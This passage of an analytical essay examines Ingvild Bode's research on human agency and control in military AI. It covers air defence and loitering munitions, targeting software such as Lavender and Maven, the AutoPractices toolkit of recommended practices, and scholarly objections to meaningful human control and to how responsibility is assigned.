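Alternatively, the accepted meaning of the rules may stay the same while practice continues to differ from it. Lawyers would still say that the law requires real deliberation, even though crews get ten seconds to decide. The law would remain formally intact but matter less. This second outcome seems easier to challenge because critics could still hold an army to a standard that its own government accepts, whereas the first would remove that standard.

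Targeted killing shows how slow and partial such a change can be. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most states, including the United States, publicly condemned it. The United States later defended it as self-defence, and other governments acknowledged doing it too. Bode concludes that it now seems more acceptable against terrorist suspects, but that the prohibition on assassination remains largely intact, since few states regularly carry out targeted killings. Unlike in the air defence case, the United States argued for its practice in public, which gave other states something to object to.

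### Whether the theory holds up

The objection that a habit is not yet a norm still stands, and Bode and Huelss concede much of it. They write that normality and normativity are typically impossible to separate in practice, and that how the first leads to the second needs further, detailed study. They also leave open whether every norm carries a sense of what is right.

Further studies could look for cases in which designers follow a routine that necessity does not require. For example, engineers might design a slow drone that can wait an hour before it attacks, but still give its operator only ten seconds to object. Time pressure could not explain the short window, so habit probably would. If colleagues then criticised an engineer for proposing a longer window, they would be treating ten seconds as a norm in the strict sense.

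Air defence is a poor case for this test because its crews are nearly always short of time. Hawley's complaint about the rule that made Patriot crews ask permission could mean that people had come to see automatic fire as the proper way to use the weapon, or only that the rule did not work against ballistic missiles. Loitering munitions are more informative because some can circle for hours. If a person does approve every strike, as most manufacturers say, the small human role in air defence has not simply spread to weapons where it is unnecessary.

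Lesch, a political scientist in Frankfurt, raises another objection from within norm research. Lesch argues that some theories of practice perpetuate a structural bias, and prefers the sociology of Luc Boltanski, which pays more attention to how people criticise and justify what they do. The criticism has some force against Bode's account, in which crews and engineers mostly absorb the routines they inherit. Yet Hawley criticised the Patriot from inside the army, and the military changed its firing rules after the accidents, so practitioners can also scrutinise a practice without the UN talks in Geneva.

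The evidence is also uneven. Bode and Huelss recommend interviews and participant observation for studying hidden practices, and admit that norm researchers' limited technical knowledge makes weapon design especially difficult to study. Bode used participant observation in Geneva, but for the weapons themselves she relied mainly on the air defence catalogue and the accidents. She therefore knows much more about how diplomats talk than about how crews normally work. By her own standard, a practice carries more weight when more states perform it. Many states operate air defence systems, but this does not show that their crews share an understanding of what an operator should do.

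Bode and Huelss consider public debate vital because it can draw attention to harmful practices and begin to change them, provided that someone works out what the agreed principles require of designers, trainers and users. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" would need a lot of this work. If a treaty used it without specifying how much time or information an operator must have, armies could declare their current routines appropriate to the context, and the treaty would confirm the norm that Bode wants it to correct.

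After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then write stricter rules without a Russian or American veto, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. In Bode and Huelss's terms, the likely result is collision, with members changing their practices while major military powers keep theirs. The landmine ban shows that such a treaty can still be worth making, because many armies gave up mines although the United States and Russia never joined. It also shows that the change can be undone, since several European states have recently left the ban, citing threats from Russia, as ThePrint noted.

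## Targeting software, shared agency and the objections to human control

Armies also use decision support systems, software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to the people who formally decide. Since a person makes the decision, such software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The expert group in Geneva has concentrated on weapons. In AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, Bode's team told the UN that this focus neglects the earlier stages of targeting, and warned that if people approve the suggestions only as a formality, the software in effect plays an autonomous role.

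### How the software narrows the decision

Suppose targeting software has combined phone records, drone video and old reports, detected that lorries stop at a house every night, and labelled the house a weapons store. An analyst can reject the proposed target, but has forty more to review.

In the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode 2025), Bode explains why the analyst may have little room to decide. Sensors collect more data than people can review, so armies add software, which speeds up the whole process and leaves less time for each judgment. The output also lacks context that people need to understand behaviour. For example, the lorries might be collecting bread from a bakery.

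Armies also tend to connect several systems, and this complexity adds to the problem. One program's label of "weapons store" may depend on another program's estimate of who owns a phone. Each analyst may respond sensibly to one output without anyone judging the case as a whole.

People also tend to trust a system's output over their own reasoning. This automation bias gets worse under stress. In her May 2025 policy note, Bode adds action bias, a preference for acting over doing nothing. According to AutoNorms, software that recommends a course of action can make such biases worse because it restricts the options people consider.

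The law requires judgments that software may not be able to make. *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* concludes that such software is unfit to advise on whether expected civilian harm would be excessive, because the way it produces its output differs substantively from the way a legal assessment is made.

The best-known reports of such software in use concern Lavender, an Israeli system, and Bode cites them as evidence that software can turn people into cogs. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly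 a tenth of cases. The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If Abraham's account is accurate, Lavender is better evidence for Bode's theory than the Patriot is. A Patriot crew has only seconds to decide because a missile may be on its way, whereas nothing comparable forced officers to judge a suspect in 20 seconds. The software made it possible to propose so many targets, but it was commanders who decided to accept such brief checks.

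Bode names two other widely reported cases, the software used in Ukraine and the American Project Maven. Marijn Hoijtink writes in the forum article *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) that Maven began in 2017 as a pilot programme for automatically detecting objects in images and now supports Ukrainian operations. Bode treats these few cases as representative because they show diverse uses, but diversity does not make them representative. Journalists are more likely to report alarming uses than dull ones, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

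### From control to agency

Decision support systems led Bode to prefer the term "human agency" to "control". "Control" suggests that one person directs a machine, usually at the end of the process. The analyst in the example has complete control over whether to approve the strike, but the software has already shaped what the analyst knows about the house. Human agency includes understanding the situation as well as making the decision.

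She contrasts this with the way Western militaries talk about "human-machine teaming". In her policy brief, she traces their thinking to engineers' lists of what people do better and what machines do better. A 2018 British concept note uses the same division to decide which tasks to automate. The lists are based on the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Critics within engineering found that these substitutions create new weaknesses, such as lapses in attention among people who now only monitor the machine.

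In Bode's view, the analyst can control the software by adjusting it and rejecting its proposals, but those proposals also influence what the analyst notices and which options come to mind. Bode calls this distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises between people and machines. The idea comes from science and technology studies, where some scholars count things as well as people as participants in a process.

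Bode places forms of distributed agency on a spectrum. An analyst who asks the software to list every lorry that visited a known depot, and then studies the list, makes much more of the decision than one who receives a finished target and a score. Bode thinks leaving more to machines may be less problematic in data processing than in nominating targets. She suggests that militaries map their own practices along the spectrum and see which way they are moving.

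This would be difficult, because the spectrum has no unit of measurement. Its two ends, labelled "human agency" and "machine agency", are also hard to reconcile with Bode's theory. She rejects the idea of a machine agency separate from people, because people design the software and label its data. It would be simpler to say that designers' earlier choices reach the analyst through the software. That would account for most of what she describes without treating the machine as a participant.

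At a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026, Bode (2026) described decision support systems as perhaps the best illustration of nominal human control, the appearance of control without the means to exercise it. She said operators have the final say in verifying and validating targets, but may leave the difficult thinking to the software and then miss its mistakes. She also argued that a sufficient capacity for human agency is emerging as a possible condition for complying with the laws of war. She gave the example of the Geneva group's rolling text, whose measures she reads as attempts to prevent nominal control, though she acknowledged that it does not explicitly mention this aim.

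### What HuMach has published

Distributed agency is HuMach's central idea, but most of the published work on it comes from Bode's other projects or can't be clearly attributed to one project. Her policy brief lists HuMach among three projects she leads and does not credit the argument to any one of them. The UN submission came from AutoNorms. CORDIS credits AutoPractices with the toolkit and two 2025 articles, one of them by Ariel Conn and Bode on responsibility in the early stages of developing military AI. The other, *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues 2025), covers agency from a system's development to its retirement. It describes the present as a decisive phase because governments now have to spell out their principles in practical terms.

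Little has appeared under HuMach's name beyond a plan and a talk. The Center for War Studies last edited the project's page in August 2024, a week after HuMach began, and the page lists no publications. In March 2025, according to Lund University (2025), Anna Nadibaidze presented the project's research objectives and some limitations of meaningful human control as a concept.

HuMach's theory of distributed agency and its study of soldiers' room to deliberate are still plans. The project's outside partners include researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and from the British military academy at Sandhurst, the latter in a personal capacity. The study of deliberation could matter most, because Bode's account of targeting software currently relies on press reports and psychological research on other kinds of automation. Observing analysts at work, or testing them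 on realistic cases, would show whether they defer to the software as much as she expects.

### Four steps and a toolkit

Bode's 2025 policy note recommends that governments first decide what role the person should have. That role might be to correct errors, act as a fail-safe, slow the process down, protect human dignity or ensure that someone is accountable. These roles have different requirements. For example, someone who must correct the software's errors needs independent information, while someone who must slow the process down mainly needs permission to wait.

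Next, militaries should map where working with machines helps or hinders human agency. They should then decide what balance is acceptable, with different thresholds for different levels of risk. Bode insists that this is an ethical choice, which policymakers should make explicitly. Lastly, militaries should build knowledge about human-machine interaction into their rules, drawing on research from other fields where mistakes can be fatal.

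This plan's weakness is that it leaves much of the judgment to the institutions whose routines caused the problem. An army that considers 20 seconds enough could complete the mapping and reach the same conclusion, although it would at least have to state its reasons.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a more detailed toolkit of 54 sets of practices, arranged by the stages of a system's life. The survey behind it had eight open questions, such as which activities would harm human agency. Nadibaidze and Bode sorted the survey and interview answers into eight themes, one of which was that AI should not reduce human decisions to a veto or nominal approval.

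At the workshops in May and June 2025, participants discussed the themes and worked through an invented case about a swarm of underwater drones. For instance, they had to choose whether the drones should select which data to send or send everything and accept delays. The team then drafted the toolkit and revised it after asking the 21 workshop participants for comments. In all, 49 people took part in the project.

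One of the practices is that designers should show on the screen the data points that led the software to select a target, offer several courses of action, and avoid nudging the user towards one of them. In the house example, the analyst might then see that the case rests on a three-week-old phone record and the nightly lorries, and could choose to keep watching the house.

Another practice is to require more human intervention when the risk is higher. Before anyone uses the system, officials set risk thresholds and decide what each requires. For a house on an inhabited street, they might require a second reviewer and a separate source of intelligence. If no other source is available, the analysts wait, which the toolkit calls "tactical patience". This would directly counter the pressure of the queue, but the army would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

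The toolkit also recommends keeping a record, like an aircraft's black box, of malfunctions, accidents and events as the people involved saw them. If the house turned out to be a bakery, investigators could use the record to find out what the analyst had seen before approving the strike. The record would also have to include an explanation of the software's reasoning, which is difficult to produce with many current systems. The team expects AI agents, which act without direct human guidance, to require further changes to the practices.

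At the UN meeting, Bode stressed the toolkit's advice on challenging outputs and reporting problems, and called for consistent records of concerns and known risks.

These proposals are sensible, but the project collected expert opinion and did not test whether the practices work. The team chose the experts, and the survey asked them how to ensure human agency, so their agreement that it matters is unsurprising. An experiment could show two groups of analysts the same cases on different screens, include some false targets, and count how many each group catches.

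### Objections to meaningful human control

The oldest objection to "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is vague. Wood (2026), a philosopher, writes in *Ethics and Information Technology* that the organisation Article 36 gave only a passing account of what the phrase required. He adds that some later definitions are implicit bans, because they rule out ever using an autonomous system in a fully autonomous way.

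AutoPractices addresses part of this with a usable definition of human agency. An officer with 20 seconds per suspect, for example, would probably not meet its requirement to deliberate before deciding. But the toolkit sets no minimum time and often relies on words such as "appropriate", so much of the vagueness remains when an army has to set thresholds.

Other critics object to the word "control". The United States prefers "judgment", and its policy requires autonomous weapons to be understandable to trained operators, to give clear feedback on their status, and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, has proposed "meaningful human command", under which people would authorise a system's actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their medical care. Both terms make it easier to count decisions made long before an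 attack as human involvement. Bode now often speaks of "judgment and control" together and argues that both depend on human agency, so changing the word would not help an analyst who has no time to think.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, places control in the whole targeting process rather than with one operator. For example, a pilot who bombs a planned target may never see it, and relies on the analysts, lawyers and commanders who approved it earlier. Bode has largely accepted this point. In 2021 she and Watts gave priority to control at the moment of use, but only six of the toolkit's 54 sets specifically concern command and use in the field, while 18 concern the stages before and during development. She can still reply that decision support systems operate in the earlier stages on which Ekelhof relies. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all depend on the same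 output, their approvals are not three independent checks.

Wood goes further and argues that a weapon can be permissible even if nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. In his view, people can control it by setting limits beforehand on where it operates and what it may attack. He compares this to setting a thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, which then carries out his will by adjusting the heating without his input. If the thermostat lowers the temperature during a visit from a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous, Wood has failed in a moral duty but still controls the thermostat. He calls such systems "will-extending" and distinguishes them from "will-offloading" ones.

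The comparison is helpful, but it also shows where Bode would disagree. Wood could have known about the visit, while someone who launches a loitering munition may have no way of learning that a bus has since entered the search area. Bode sees that missing information as weakening control itself, whereas Wood would presumably treat it as a reason to set tighter limits or not to launch. The two views lead to the same judgment in many cases, including a short search over empty desert. The AutoPractices team consulted Wood and cites his article on operational constraints, but Bode and Watts still want a person to assess each strike. Their requirement offers more protection when conditions change unexpectedly, provided the person has enough time and information to notice.

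The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects that the frame of meaningful human control leaves out democratic control of war. An analyst might examine every target carefully in a war that the public never had a chance to debate. The toolkit touches on this by asking political leaders to consider whether AI might lower the threshold for using force and whether it is the right tool at all, but it gives parliaments and voters no particular role. Bode could reasonably answer that a rule about attacks cannot also settle who may start a war. Still, she has reason, on her own theory, to take the objection seriously, because she wants public debate to correct norms that armies have developed out of sight.

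### Who is responsible for a shared decision

Distributed agency could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The laws of war address people, and no court can punish software. In her policy brief, Bode warns that the person in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a process they barely influenced. Or there may be a responsibility gap, where nobody seems to be at fault because the designers did not foresee the strike and the analyst could not understand the output. AutoNorms points out that people may also feel less responsible when a machine has done much of the analysis.

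Wood's terminology avoids some of this difficulty. He holds that current systems are not agents and do not really make decisions, so responsibility stays with the people who use them. Bode's practical proposals are closer to this view than her theory suggests. She wants governments to assign specific duties to specific people throughout a system's life, and the toolkit's records would help investigators trace what each person did.

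In the bakery case, such records might show that a designer had hidden the age of the phone data, that a tester had reported the problem, and that a commander had ignored the report and demanded forty decisions an hour. Each of them, and the analyst, could answer for part of the result. It would still be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, because a conviction generally requires proof of a particular person's intent or knowledge, and each of them may have known only a fragment. Participants in AutoPractices also stressed that people can be held accountable for a system's effects only if they can foresee them reasonably well. If nobody could foresee what the software would do, the main fault would lie with whoever approved its use.
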